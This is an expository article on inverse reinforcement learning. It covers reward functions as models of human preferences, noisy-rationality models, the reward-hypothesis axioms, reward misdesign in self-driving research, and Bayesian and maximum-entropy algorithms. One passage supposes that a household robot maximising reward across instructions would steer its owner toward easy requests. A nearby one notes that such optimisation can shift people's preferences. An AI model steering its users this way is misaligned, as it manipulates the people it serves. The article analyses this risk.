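# Reward functions as models of human preferences, and how far a robot can rely on them

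## Rewards, policies and learning an objective from behaviour

A reward function is a rule that gives a number to each state, action or transition in a task, with higher numbers for better outcomes. In reinforcement learning, an engineer writes such a rule, and an algorithm then adjusts a robot's behaviour by trial and error to maximise the total. Some tasks come with an obvious rule. In chess, a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, and programs trained only on those scores, by playing against themselves, now beat the best human players. Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, two examples they take from Christiano and colleagues, have no such obvious rule. Anyone who tries to write one has to weigh speed against spills and scratches, usually with little idea how much each should count.

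Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour, such as a person showing a robot how to do a chore. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the robot to maximise that function. The inferred function is a model of what the person wants, and the robot will maximise it even if it is wrong.

### A cup, a laptop and two routes

Take a robot arm that carries a full cup across a table. The short route takes 4 s and passes over a laptop. The long route takes 6 s and avoids it. The owner of the laptop would like the drink soon but would rather not have it in the keyboard, so a plausible reward is

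reward = −(seconds taken) − $w$ if the cup passes over the laptop,

and simply −(seconds taken) if it doesn't. The weight $w$ is the number of extra seconds the owner would accept to keep the cup away from the laptop. Suppose the true value is 3. The short route then scores −4 − 3 = −7 and the long route −6, so the owner prefers the long route by one point. At $w$ = 2 the routes tie, and below that the short one wins. The robot can measure seconds and see the laptop, but nobody has told it $w$.

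Researchers have given robots nearly the same task. In an example from University of Washington lecture slides (2020), the arm must hold a cup upright and not move above electronics. The reward uses about 95 yes-or-no features (measured properties of the situation), including distances to objects and the gripper's orientation.

### The vocabulary

The usual formal setting is a Markov decision process, which is a set of states and actions together with rules for what follows from what. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give compact definitions, which in plainer words come to this:

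- A state $s$ is a description of the situation at one moment, complete enough to predict what can come next. For the cup it includes the positions of the arm and the laptop.
- An action $a$ is something the robot can do in a state, such as moving the gripper ten centimetres to the left.
- The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. Together with the starting state they make up what researchers call the dynamics.
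- The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards: a reward $t$ steps away counts for $\gamma^t$ of its face value. At $\gamma$ = 0.9 a reward ten steps off keeps about 35% of its worth; the cup example uses $\gamma$ = 1, so nothing shrinks.
- The return is the total discounted reward along one course of behaviour, $G = \sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$. The scores −7 and −6 are returns.
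- A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.
- The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the return to expect from state $s$ onwards under policy $\pi$.
- The Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the return to expect from taking action $a$ first and following $\pi$ afterwards, that is, the expected value of $R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^\pi(s')$.
- An optimal policy is one whose expected return no other policy exceeds.

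If the choice of route counts as a single action at the start, the Q-values are −7 for the short route and −6 for the long one, so the optimal value is −6 and the optimal policy always takes the long route. Reinforcement learning uses the reward to find that policy, whereas IRL tries to infer the reward from behaviour, usually with the dynamics already known.

### How the idea arose

In 1998, the computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the problem of finding the reward function that an agent (an animal, a person or a machine) is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour over time, its sensory inputs and a model of its surroundings. Arora and Doshi (2018) recount in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that he hoped for computational models of human and animal behaviour, which are hard to specify by hand.

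Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal and offered three algorithms for choosing one. Two of the algorithms need the demonstrator's entire policy. The third needs only a finite set of recorded trajectories, which is likely all that anyone can get from a person. Ng and Russell also found that many different reward functions fit the same behaviour.

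Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed how a robot can perform well despite that difficulty. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The return is then the same weighted sum of the feature totals, so a policy whose expected totals match the demonstrator's has the same expected return, whatever the weights are. For the cup, the features are seconds spent and passes over the laptop, and the owner's totals are 6 and 0. A robot that also averages 6 and 0 does exactly as well as the owner, whether $w$ is 3 or 30.

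Abbeel and Ng's algorithm alternates between finding reward weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far and training a new policy on those weights. It stops once the demonstrator's lead is small. Abbeel and Ng showed that this takes few rounds and produces a policy that performs nearly as well as the demonstrator on the true reward, even though the algorithm may never recover that reward.

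A remote-controlled helicopter was the early application of IRL that drew most attention. Arora and Doshi describe how IRL inferred an expert operator's trade-offs among 24 features from recorded flights, and how reinforcement learning on the inferred reward then taught a physical helicopter advanced manoeuvres.

### Why infer a reward when one could copy the actions?

Behaviour cloning, the obvious alternative, fits a policy directly to pairs of states and actions, much as one fits a classifier to labelled pictures, without using a reward. One weakness is that the training pairs come from states the demonstrator visited, while the robot's own policy determines which states it visits. A small mistake may take it to a state that no demonstration covered. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) calls this mismatch distributional shift and treats it as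 the method's fundamental challenge.

The other weakness, which has more to do with why IRL exists, is that a cloned policy may fail when the environment changes. Suppose every demonstration had the laptop in its old place, and somebody then moves it under the long route. A cloned policy still carries the cup along the long route, for a return of −9. A robot that has the reward function can plan again and take the short route, which now scores −4. Arora and Doshi credit Russell with the general argument that the reward function still applies after the environment changes, whereas even a slight change, such as more noise in the effects of actions, is likely to make a learned policy unusable, with no straightforward way to revise it.

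In a worked example in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) moved a cloned policy into a new environment and got "quite meaningless behaviors", in one case from the same starting state. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment in which Fu and colleagues disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged "ant". An ant trained only to be indistinguishable from its demonstrator failed completely. Training on a reward that Fu and colleagues had inferred with transfer in mind produced a new crawling gait.

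Economists infer preferences for much the same reason. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, and the tax has varied so little that past behaviour gives hardly any evidence of how buyers would respond to a different one. Gillingham and colleagues therefore estimated car buyers' preferences under the existing tax and used them to compute what those buyers would do under other taxes. Rawat and Rust, who describe the study, show that the economists' models and a leading form of IRL are nearly equivalent mathematically.

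But *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) notes that more than one reward can explain the same behaviour, so the one an algorithm picks may recommend the wrong actions under new dynamics. According to *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a learned preference for certain kinds of road can guide planning to a new destination, but only if it is stable and doesn't reflect one city's congestion or sensor faults. With enough data, the approach can still work at scale. Rawat and Rust cite a route-preference model with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips, whose recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%.

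Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) measured the problem in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, using random decision problems with 20 states and 5 actions. Each method learned from 100 demonstrations and was then tested on 1,000 unfamiliar sets of dynamics. The score is the worst shortfall from the best achievable value, multiplied by 100, so lower is better. When all the demonstrations came from a single set of dynamics, IRL scored 18.2 and behaviour cloning 15.1, so inferring a reward if anything hurt slightly. When the demonstrations cycled through ten very different sets, IRL scored 3.2.

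An imitation method designed for varied dynamics scored 4.9 on the same test, so most of the improvement there probably came from the variety of the demonstrations. Inferring a reward made a bigger difference on a second collection, in which some dynamics resembled each other and others didn't. Cycling through that collection gave IRL a score of 19.6, hardly better than cloning at 20.0, but when the algorithm chose which dynamics to see demonstrations in, IRL reached 12.6, while the robust imitation method scored 24.5. The demonstrator was simulated throughout and behaved exactly as the algorithm assumed, whereas people fit such assumptions less closely.

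### Imitating a person and learning what the person wants

Skalse and Abate distinguish two motives for IRL, which call for different standards of success. One is imitation, where the reward is a means of getting the robot to behave well, and it doesn't much matter whether it matches the demonstrator's real intentions. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee fits this motive because it covers the robot's performance but not the reward weights.

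The other motive is to learn what the person wants. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, 2016) formalizes this problem as a game between a human and a robot. Both players receive reward according to the human's reward function, which the robot doesn't know at first.

A robot can pass the first standard and fail the second. With the table as it stands, a robot that has inferred $w$ = 30 takes the long route, just as the owner would. If someone then clutters the table so that the long route takes 12 s, the owner, whose true $w$ is 3, would accept the risk to the laptop and take the short route (−7 against −12). The robot would still take the long route, because the short route scores −34 on the reward it inferred. Its earlier good behaviour was therefore rather weak evidence that it had the right reward.

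### From the person's objective to the robot's policy

Four things connect a person's wants to the robot's behaviour: the person's objective, the human model, the inferred reward and the trained policy. Skalse and Abate formalise most of this chain. The person has a true reward function $R^\star$, and some process $g$ turns it into the behaviour $g(R^\star)$ that the robot observes. Because the learning algorithm doesn't have $g$, it uses a human model $f$, an assumed rule by which rewards produce behaviour, and finds a reward $R_H$ for which $f(R_H) = g(R^\star)$. If $f$ and $g$ differ, the human model is misspecified, and $R_H$ can be wrong even with unlimited data. Reinforcement learning then turns $R_H$ into a policy.

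Something can go wrong at each link, and the cup is enough to show how:

1. The person's objective may not fit the assumed form of reward. If the owner also minds the cup passing over a pile of letters, no value of $w$ will express that.
2. The human model may misread behaviour. Say the owner once takes the short route because the phone rang. A model that treats every choice as optimal concludes that $w$ is at most 2. (More forgiving models let people choose the better route only with some probability, and then somebody has to decide what the probability is.)
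3. The inferred reward may be the wrong one among those that fit. A single trip by the long route, even from a perfectly rational owner, is compatible with any $w$ from 2 upwards.
4. The trained policy may turn a wrong number into a wrong action. A robot that has inferred $w$ = 1 scores the short route at −5 and the long one at −6. It goes over the laptop, and the owner gets −7 where −6 was available. Had it inferred 2.5, which is also wrong, it would have taken the long route and the mistake would have cost the owner nothing.

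## What a reward function says about a person's preferences

A reward function that models what a person wants is a detailed claim about their preferences. It ranks all trajectories (complete courses of behaviour) by their return, which is the sum of the rewards along each one. When the outcome is uncertain, the robot maximises the expected return, so the reward function also ranks gambles.

For the owner of the laptop, $w$ = 3 therefore implies more than a preference for the long route. Suppose the arm could also take a 4 s path that skirts the laptop, but on which it drifts over the keyboard half the time. The expected return of this path is −4 − 3/2 = −5.5, which beats the long route's −6. A robot with this reward would choose the riskier path whenever the chance of drifting was below two in three. The owner might agree with that choice, but we can't infer this if the owner has only said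 that the long route is better than the short one.

### When a sum of rewards can represent a preference

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which says that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a numerical reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out the conditions a person's preferences must meet for the hypothesis to hold.

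They start from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s, and apply it to preferences between gambles over histories, where a history is a full record of what the agent observed and did. The theorem has four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two gambles, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent. "I can't compare them" isn't an available answer.
- Transitivity: someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
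- Independence: someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin that pays an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to the same coin with a banana on heads, however the coin is weighted.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function $u$ over histories whose expected values rank the gambles in the same order as the preferences do.

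Robots trained by reinforcement learning normally use a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step. One can always define the reward for a step as the utility it adds to the history so far, but that reward may depend on the whole history, in which case the robot would need a complete memory to compute it.

To get one, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Take a step $t$ and two possible continuations, A and B. Putting $t$ in front of both must multiply the difference between them by a factor $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1, which is the same whatever A and B are:

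$$u(t\cdot A) - u(t\cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A) - u(B)]$$

Bowling and colleagues state the axiom as a preference between gambles, without mentioning utility. When $\gamma(t) = 1$, the axiom requires that someone with an even chance of a wonderful evening or a dull one not care which would begin with a five-minute wait.

Utility takes the form $u(t\cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$ if and only if the person's preferences satisfy all five axioms. This is the reward for the current step plus the discounted utility of the rest. If $\gamma$ is constant, it is the ordinary discounted return. The person's preferences over all gambles determine the reward except for its unit, but quite different rewards can rank the policies in a single environment identically.

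### Wants that break the axioms

Suppose the cup's owner wants the drink as fast as possible, provided that the chance of its crossing the laptop stays at or below 10%. The owner prefers the long route to the short one, which breaks the limit. But the owner also prefers a robot that takes the short route one time in ten to a robot that never does, because the first is faster on average and still within the limit. Together, these preferences violate independence, and no value of $w$ reproduces them, because if the short route scores below the long one, so does any mixture of the two. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that objectives with constraints can violate both independence and continuity. They conclude that such objectives don't always count as goals in their sense, but an engineer may still need to enforce a safety limit.

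A Markov reward can't express some other preferences because they depend on the past. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent on a grid that should pick any one of four directions and keep to it. If the agent's state is just its position, no Markov reward makes those four policies better than all the others. In the paper's smallest example, there are two states and two actions, and the agent should take a different action in each state.

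The same difficulty arises, with simpler arithmetic, when a robot serves two guests in turn, each with a blue or a red cup. The owner wants the cups to match and doesn't mind the colour. If the state records only which guest is next, a Markov reward consists of four numbers: $b_1$ and $r_1$ for giving the first guest blue or red, and $b_2$ and $r_2$ for the second. The matching pairs score $b_1 + b_2$ and $r_1 + r_2$, while the mixed pairs score $b_1 + r_2$ and $r_1 + b_2$. The two matching scores add up to the same total as the two mixed scores, even if the second cup's reward is discounted, so the matching pairs can't both beat both mixed pairs.

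A reward function can express a preference for matching cups if the state includes the colour of the first cup. The reward is then 1 if the second cup matches it and 0 otherwise. Bowling and colleagues attribute the failure with the original state to a violation of their fifth axiom, since the first step changes which second step is better. They note that Abel and colleagues later repaired their own example by constructing a richer state. Risk aversion can also require a larger state. Suppose an agent receives 0 or 1 by luck, then chooses 0 or 1. If it strongly dislikes variance in the total, it should choose the opposite of what it received, which it can only do if its state includes the first draw.

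With this repair, remembering ten two-way choices multiplies the number of states by 1,024, and someone has to know in advance which facts are worth remembering. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give the desire to keep a promise as an example of something that is hard to express as a reward without such careful engineering. Some preferences also concern what the robot could do, not only what it does. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) treats these "modal" tasks as a separate class, alongside multi-objective and risk-sensitive tasks, and derives conditions for when a Markov reward can express them.

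Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and computed whether any Markov reward would make exactly those policies optimal. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no such reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. The tasks people actually set are probably more orderly than these random ones. Abel and colleagues also found that a task can be expressible in each of several environments even though no single reward expresses it in all of them. This finding is more relevant to robots that infer rewards, because it limits the main argument for inferring a reward, which is that the reward still applies after somebody moves the laptop.

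### Testing driving rewards against human risk

Continuity suggests a practical test of an existing reward function. The test compares a safe default with a gamble that can succeed or fail, finds the probability of failure at which both have the same expected return, and checks whether people would accept those odds. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) applied it to rewards from published research on self-driving cars in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. For nine of the ten papers they studied most closely, they could estimate the return of a drive that reaches its destination, a drive that crashes halfway and a car that stays parked.

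Knox and colleagues began with a comparison that needs no probabilities. Presumably everyone would rather leave a car parked than send it to a certain crash, yet seven of the nine rewards scored the crash higher. One of the seven was for a racing video game, which they don't hold to real-world standards. The reward published with the CARLA driving simulator, for instance, gives one point per metre of progress and takes off only 0.00002 points for total collision damage. They estimate that a car that crashes halfway along a 1 km route scores 501, while a parked car scores 0.

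The other two rewards put the three outcomes in the right order, so Knox and colleagues solved for the probability of success $p$ at which driving and staying parked score the same:

$$p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash}) = G(\text{parked})$$

One of the two, by Isele and colleagues, is for crossing an intersection. It gives −0.01 for every 0.2 s that passes, −10 for a collision and +1 for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assumed a 20 m crossing that takes 4 s, and a 20 s time limit for the car that never moves:

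- success: 1 − 20 × 0.01 = 0.8
- crash halfway: −10 − 10 × 0.01 = −10.1
- parked: −100 × 0.01 = −1

This gives $p = 9.1/10.9 = 0.835$. Under this reward, crossing is as good as waiting when 16.5% of attempts end in a crash. Knox and colleagues convert that rate to one collision every 0.11 km.

The other reward comes from LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds. Its break-even point is $p$ = 0.9617, or a crash on 3.8% of 40 m drives, which works out at one collision every 1.02 km. (The appendix prints a return of −515.71 for the crash, but the reward's own formula gives about −2,342, and that is the value that yields 0.9617.)

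For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rate of a drunk American driver aged 16–17 by multiplying the rate of police-reported crashes for that age group by 37. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than that. Even under LeTS-Drive's reward, the strictest, driving would score higher than parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager. The comparison implies that the teenager drives about 2,000 km per collision. To require a car to drive even that safely, the intersection reward would need a collision penalty of roughly 180,000 instead of 10.

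The break-even points are approximate. Isele and colleagues allowed 60 s at intersections with a blocked view, and using that limit would lower the parked car's score to −3 and raise the tolerable crash rate from 16.5% to 35%. But adjustments of this size are far too small to close a 2,000-fold gap.

A designer might defend the small penalties by arguing that a learner penalised too heavily for collisions will learn never to move. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, and propose starting with a better policy or raising the collision penalty gradually during training until it reaches its true value. They also asked the designers how they had chosen their rewards, and all eight who answered had adjusted the numbers by trial and error until the trained car behaved satisfactorily. It therefore seems unlikely that anyone meant −10 as a considered judgement of how bad a crash is, and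 a robot might do better to treat such a number as evidence of what its designer wanted.

The test also works on rewards that an algorithm has inferred, and it may be more useful there because there is usually no true reward to compare them with. A reward that passes could still be wrong, since other gambles might expose other errors. Knox and colleagues give an example that doesn't involve crashes. If a reward counts the fraction of the route completed, a taxi that always stops halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. The researchers would much prefer the cancellations for their own commutes. They add that how bad it is to end up short of a drug store depends on whether the passenger needs urgent medicine or a snack.

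### Do people have preferences of the right kind?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that choosing better numbers wouldn't solve the problem, because people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and a ranking of outcomes leaves these out. The laptop's owner wants the cup kept away because a spill would ruin the keyboard. The number $w$ = 3 doesn't contain that reason, so a robot that has learned this number will also take the long way round with an empty cup. An engineer could add a measurement of how full the cup is, but they argue that some values don't reduce to observable features in this way. Judging whether an action was helpful, for example, requires working out what the other person was trying to do.

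Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also reject completeness, the assumption that a person given any two options either prefers one or finds them equally good. Someone choosing between a democratic country with a severe risk of poverty and a materially secure country without political freedom might find neither better, yet not find them equally good. If the two were equally good, a slightly higher salary in one country would settle the choice, but here it may not. A utility function can't represent this, because it gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger. The researchers cite experiments that found incomplete preferences in real people.

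The usual defence of assuming complete preferences is that incomplete ones, even if people have them, are irrational because they invite exploitation. Suppose I can't compare A with B, and A− is slightly worse than A but also incomparable with B. I might swap A for B and then B for A−, ending up worse off than I started. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, following work by Thornley and by Petersen, answer that I can avoid this by never accepting anything worse than an option I have already turned down. This seems to me to answer the charge of exploitability, but it makes my choices depend on what I turned down earlier, and a Markov reward can't take account of that unless the state records it.

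Preferences also change. When they change through learning, a robot can allow for this by aiming for what the person would want if better informed. But they can also change because the person deliberately changes their life or adapts to hardship, and in those cases the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones. A robot that maximises current preferences may also shift them in undesirable ways. Preferences differ between people too. Knox and colleagues list passengers, pedestrians, manufacturers, regulators and nearby residents among those with a stake in how a car drives, and expect the right weights to vary by region. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that adding up everyone's stated preferences would reflect what is good for them or what they could accept.

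The reply is that a reward can approximate a person's preferences within one task without capturing the whole person. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede most of this. They write that people buying groceries or planning a trip readily trade quality against cost or time against comfort, and that a single number can represent the result. They consider it acceptable to learn a reward for such tasks, provided that the system maximising it is also limited in scope. They also grant that a reward's compactness is an advantage. A list of comparisons between entire futures could represent incomplete preferences faithfully, but it would be enormous and offer little guidance in a new situation.

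Carrying a cup past a laptop is surely a narrow task. Driving is a less clear case because it involves weighing travel time against the risk of death, but governments do make that trade-off. Knox and colleagues note that the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, a figure it uses to price small reductions in the risk of death.

The approximation is harder to defend for a household robot that moves between many tasks. It could have a different reward for each instruction, but if it still maximises the total across instructions, it has an incentive to steer its owner towards requests that are easy to satisfy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest leaving outcomes under different instructions unranked, so that the robot has no reason to prefer one instruction to another. They admit that it is unclear how to build this at scale, and that systems that stay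 narrow may never need it.

Bowling and colleagues assume in their theorem that people can express their goals rationally, and they acknowledge that other theories of preference don't require completeness. They answer the objection that people often behave irrationally by distinguishing a goal from the behaviour of someone pursuing it, so that a person can have goals that satisfy all five axioms and still act on them badly. This defends the reward as a description of the goal, but a robot that learns from behaviour still has to work out which of a person's actions reflect the goal and which are mistakes.

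## Modelling human choice as noisily rational

Suppose the owner of the laptop carries the cup across the table on a hundred mornings and takes the long route on 73 of them. If people always chose the better option, the only weight that could explain this would be $w$ = 2, where the routes tie, and the 73 would be an accident. Researchers who infer rewards usually assume instead that people make mistakes, but make fewer of them when a mistake costs more. The standard version of this assumption is the Boltzmann-rational model, in which the probability of an option grows exponentially with its value:

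$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\beta V_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta V_j}}$$

Here $V_i$ is the value of option $i$, and the sum runs over the choice set, the options the robot assumes the person was choosing among. The rationality coefficient $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks the better option. With $w$ = 3, the long route is worth −6 and the short one −7. At $\beta$ = 0 the owner takes each route with probability 50%. At $\beta$ = 1 the owner takes the long route with probability $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 73%, and at $\beta$ = 5 with probability 99.3%.

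### Where the exponential comes from

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, trace the model to a choice axiom by the psychologist Duncan Luce. According to the axiom, the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available. If customers pick tea over coffee two times in three, then adding juice to the menu may win over some of them, but those who still want a hot drink must split two to one. Now give each option a positive number $v$, equal to its odds against some fixed reference option. The axiom implies that

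$$P(i) = \frac{v_i}{\sum_j v_j}$$

This leaves open how $v$ depends on value. Making it exponential is a further assumption, but there is a good argument for it. Starting the stopwatch ten seconds earlier lowers the value of every route by ten, and that shouldn't change anyone's choice. So $v(x+c)/v(y+c)$ must equal $v(x)/v(y)$ for every $c$, and the only continuous functions with this property are exponentials, $e^{\beta x}$ times a constant that cancels in the ratio.

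Economists get the same formula from a random utility model. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) describes this model. It adds a random term to each option's value, and the person picks the option with the highest total. The random terms are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. For the standard Gumbel distribution, the probability of a value below $x$ is $F(x) = \exp(-e^{-x})$. If the noise has scale $1/\beta$, we can multiply the totals by $\beta$ and compare $\beta V_i + \varepsilon_i$, where each $\varepsilon_i$ is standard Gumbel noise with density $p$.

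Option $i$ wins if every other option's noise falls short of $\varepsilon_i + \beta V_i - \beta V_j$. Averaging over $\varepsilon_i$ gives

$$P(i) = \int p(\varepsilon)\prod_{j\neq i} F(\varepsilon + \beta V_i - \beta V_j)\,d\varepsilon = \int e^{-\varepsilon}\exp(-S e^{-\varepsilon})\,d\varepsilon$$

where $S = \sum_j e^{\beta V_j - \beta V_i}$, with $i$ itself included in the sum. Substituting $t = e^{-\varepsilon}$ turns the integral into $\int_0^\infty e^{-St}dt = 1/S$, which is the Boltzmann-rational formula. Bell-shaped Gaussian noise would give a different choice rule, the Thurstone–Mosteller model. The main attraction of Gumbel noise seems to be that the integral has a simple answer.

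In Krishnamurthy's version, each member of a population picks whatever is best for them, and the noise represents what the analyst can't observe. Roboticists usually interpret the same term as human error. Choice data alone can't settle which interpretation is right, but what the robot should do depends on the answer. If the owner took the short route because the phone was ringing, they would probably want the robot to hurry too when the phone rings. If the owner had forgotten the laptop, the robot should still go round it.

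### What the noise assumes

Under either interpretation, the errors must be independent, both between the options in one choice and from one choice to the next. An owner who has never noticed the laptop will misjudge the short route every morning, and a robot using this model will treat each morning's choice as new evidence that $w$ is small. Systematic errors like this require a different human model.

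The formula also makes serious errors rare. At $\beta$ = 1, a person picks the worse of two options 27% of the time if it is worth 1 point less, 0.7% of the time if it is worth 5 points less, and about once in 22,000 choices if it is worth 10 points less. This is plausible when the person can see what is at stake, but less so when a serious mistake is easy to make. The formula also depends only on the difference in value, so a wasted second counts equally on a four-second trip and on an hour's drive, though people would probably notice it only on the short trip.

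### How a wrong β changes the inferred reward

The robot needs a value for $\beta$, and the engineer often just picks one. Suppose the true values for the owner are $w$ = 3 and $\beta$ = 1, so the robot sees the owner choose the long route 73% of the time. The log odds of that choice are 1, and in the model they equal $\beta(w-2)$, because the long route is better by $w-2$ points. A robot that assumes $\beta$ = 5 solves 5($w$ − 2) = 1 and infers $w$ = 2.2. Because it expects very few mistakes, it concludes from 27 short trips in a hundred that the owner hardly minds which route the cup takes.

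On the original table this robot still takes the long route, so nobody notices the error. Then somebody rearranges the table, and the detour adds 2.5 s instead of 2. The robot now scores the short route at −6.2 and the long one at −6.5, so it carries the cup over the laptop. The owner scores them at −7 and −6.5, and would have taken the long route.

If the robot assumes $\beta$ = 0.5, it infers $w$ = 4 and will accept a detour of up to 4 s, though the owner would accept only 3 s. This error protects the laptop only because the owner usually did. Had the true $w$ been 1, the owner would have taken the short route 73% of the time, and a robot that assumed $\beta$ = 0.5 would have inferred $w$ = 0 and ignored the laptop. If the assumed $\beta$ is too low, the robot exaggerates whatever preference the choices show, and if it is too high, the robot infers a preference closer to indifference.

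These errors arise because the example fixes the weight on time at one point per second. Suppose the robot had to learn that weight too, so that the reward is −$u$ × (seconds taken), minus $w$ if the cup passes over the laptop. The choice probabilities then depend only on the products $\beta u$ and $\beta w$. If the robot has watched the owner at enough different tables to work out both products, but assumes a $\beta$ five times too high, it infers $u$ = 0.2 and $w$ = 0.6. Avoiding the laptop is still worth three seconds, so the robot makes the choice the owner would prefer at every table. A wrong $\beta$ is harmless only when it rescales the whole reward in this way, which is the case that Skalse and Abate's theorem on robustness to $\beta$ covers. If part of the reward is fixed in advance, such as the weight on time, a wrong $\beta$ can change the robot's choices.

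A fixed weight does have the advantage of letting the robot measure $\beta$. Suppose the owner takes the long route only 27% of the time at another table, where the detour costs 4 s. The two tables give $\beta(w-2)$ = 1 and $\beta(w-4)$ = −1, and the only solution is $\beta$ = 1 and $w$ = 3. A robot that assumed $\beta$ = 5 would get $w$ = 2.2 from one table and 3.8 from the other, and this contradiction should make its engineer suspect that the assumed $\beta$ is wrong.

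### Choosing one action at a time

The cup's owner makes a single choice, but most tasks take many steps, and then the researcher has to decide what counts as an option. In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the exponential rule to each action:

$$P(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}$$

$Q^*(s,a)$ is the return from taking action $a$ and behaving optimally afterwards. The model therefore describes a person who may slip now but evaluates each action as if they would never slip again. Ramachandran and Amir also assume that the person follows a fixed policy and isn't exploring, so the probability of a whole demonstration is the product of the probabilities of its actions. Bayes' theorem combines this probability with a prior, a distribution over reward functions chosen before seeing any data, to give the posterior, the probability of each reward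 function given the demonstration.

The prior can include useful information. For example, if most states probably have negligible reward, a prior that peaks at zero is sensible.

There are far too many possible reward functions to score them all, so Ramachandran and Amir take samples with an algorithm called PolicyWalk, which wanders over a grid of candidates. One step goes like this:

1. Start from the current reward $R$ and a policy that is optimal for it.
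2. Pick a neighbouring reward $R'$ at random.
3. Compute the policy's Q-values under $R'$. If some other action now beats the policy's choice in any state, plan again, starting from the old policy. This usually takes little work because the new policy tends to be similar.
4. Move to $R'$ with probability 1 if its posterior probability is at least as high as $R$'s, and otherwise with probability equal to the ratio of the two.

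Suppose the robot has seen three long trips and one short one, assumes $\beta$ = 1, and initially considers all whole-number values of $w$ equally likely. The probability of those four trips is 0.105 if $w$ = 3 and 0.0625 if $w$ = 2. A walk at 2 always accepts a proposed move to 3, and a walk at 3 accepts 59% of proposed moves to 2. Over many steps, the walk visits each value in proportion to its posterior probability. Ramachandran and Amir proved that a robot minimises its expected loss by optimising the average of the sampled rewards.

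The denominator of the choice rule changes with the reward, but Ramachandran and Amir treat it as part of a constant. Without the denominator, the four trips would score $e^{-22-w}$, and the smallest $w$ would always score highest. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) write the denominator out in full in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

Bajgar and colleagues also avoid the repeated planning, which makes PolicyWalk slow on large problems. Their method, QVIRL, learns a distribution over Q-values and works backwards to the reward:

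$$R(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\big]$$

Computing a reward from its Q-values takes one step, whereas computing Q-values from a reward means solving the whole task. On 100 random grid worlds, QVIRL's policies averaged 70.8 on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best policy scores 100. A slower method that samples from the exact posterior averaged 75.4. QVIRL can also learn from raw screen images of Atari games.

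### Choosing a whole trajectory

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) introduced maximum-entropy IRL, in which the options are complete trajectories. The probability of a trajectory $\xi$ is proportional to $e^{R(\xi)}$, where $R(\xi)$ is its return. There is no separate $\beta$ because the reward weights absorb it.

The name comes from how they derive the exponential. Abbeel and Ng had already shown that a robot does as well as the demonstrator if its average feature totals match the demonstrator's. Many distributions over trajectories meet this condition, and Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most spread out of them. Solving for it gives an exponential of a weighted sum of features.

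To fit the weights, the algorithm climbs the log-probability of the demonstrations. For the cup, with the time weight at 1, the log-probability of a trip is −(seconds taken) − $w$ × (passes over the laptop) − log $Z$, where $Z$ is the sum in the denominator. Its slope with respect to $w$ is

expected passes under the model − observed passes.

Suppose the search starts at $w = 2$. The model predicts that half the trips will pass over the laptop, but the owner's figure is 27%. The slope is therefore 0.23, and a step of size 1 raises $w$ to 2.23. The model still predicts too many passes, so the next step raises $w$ again, and the process settles at 3. On bigger problems, most of the computation goes into the expected features, which require averaging over every trajectory the person could have taken.

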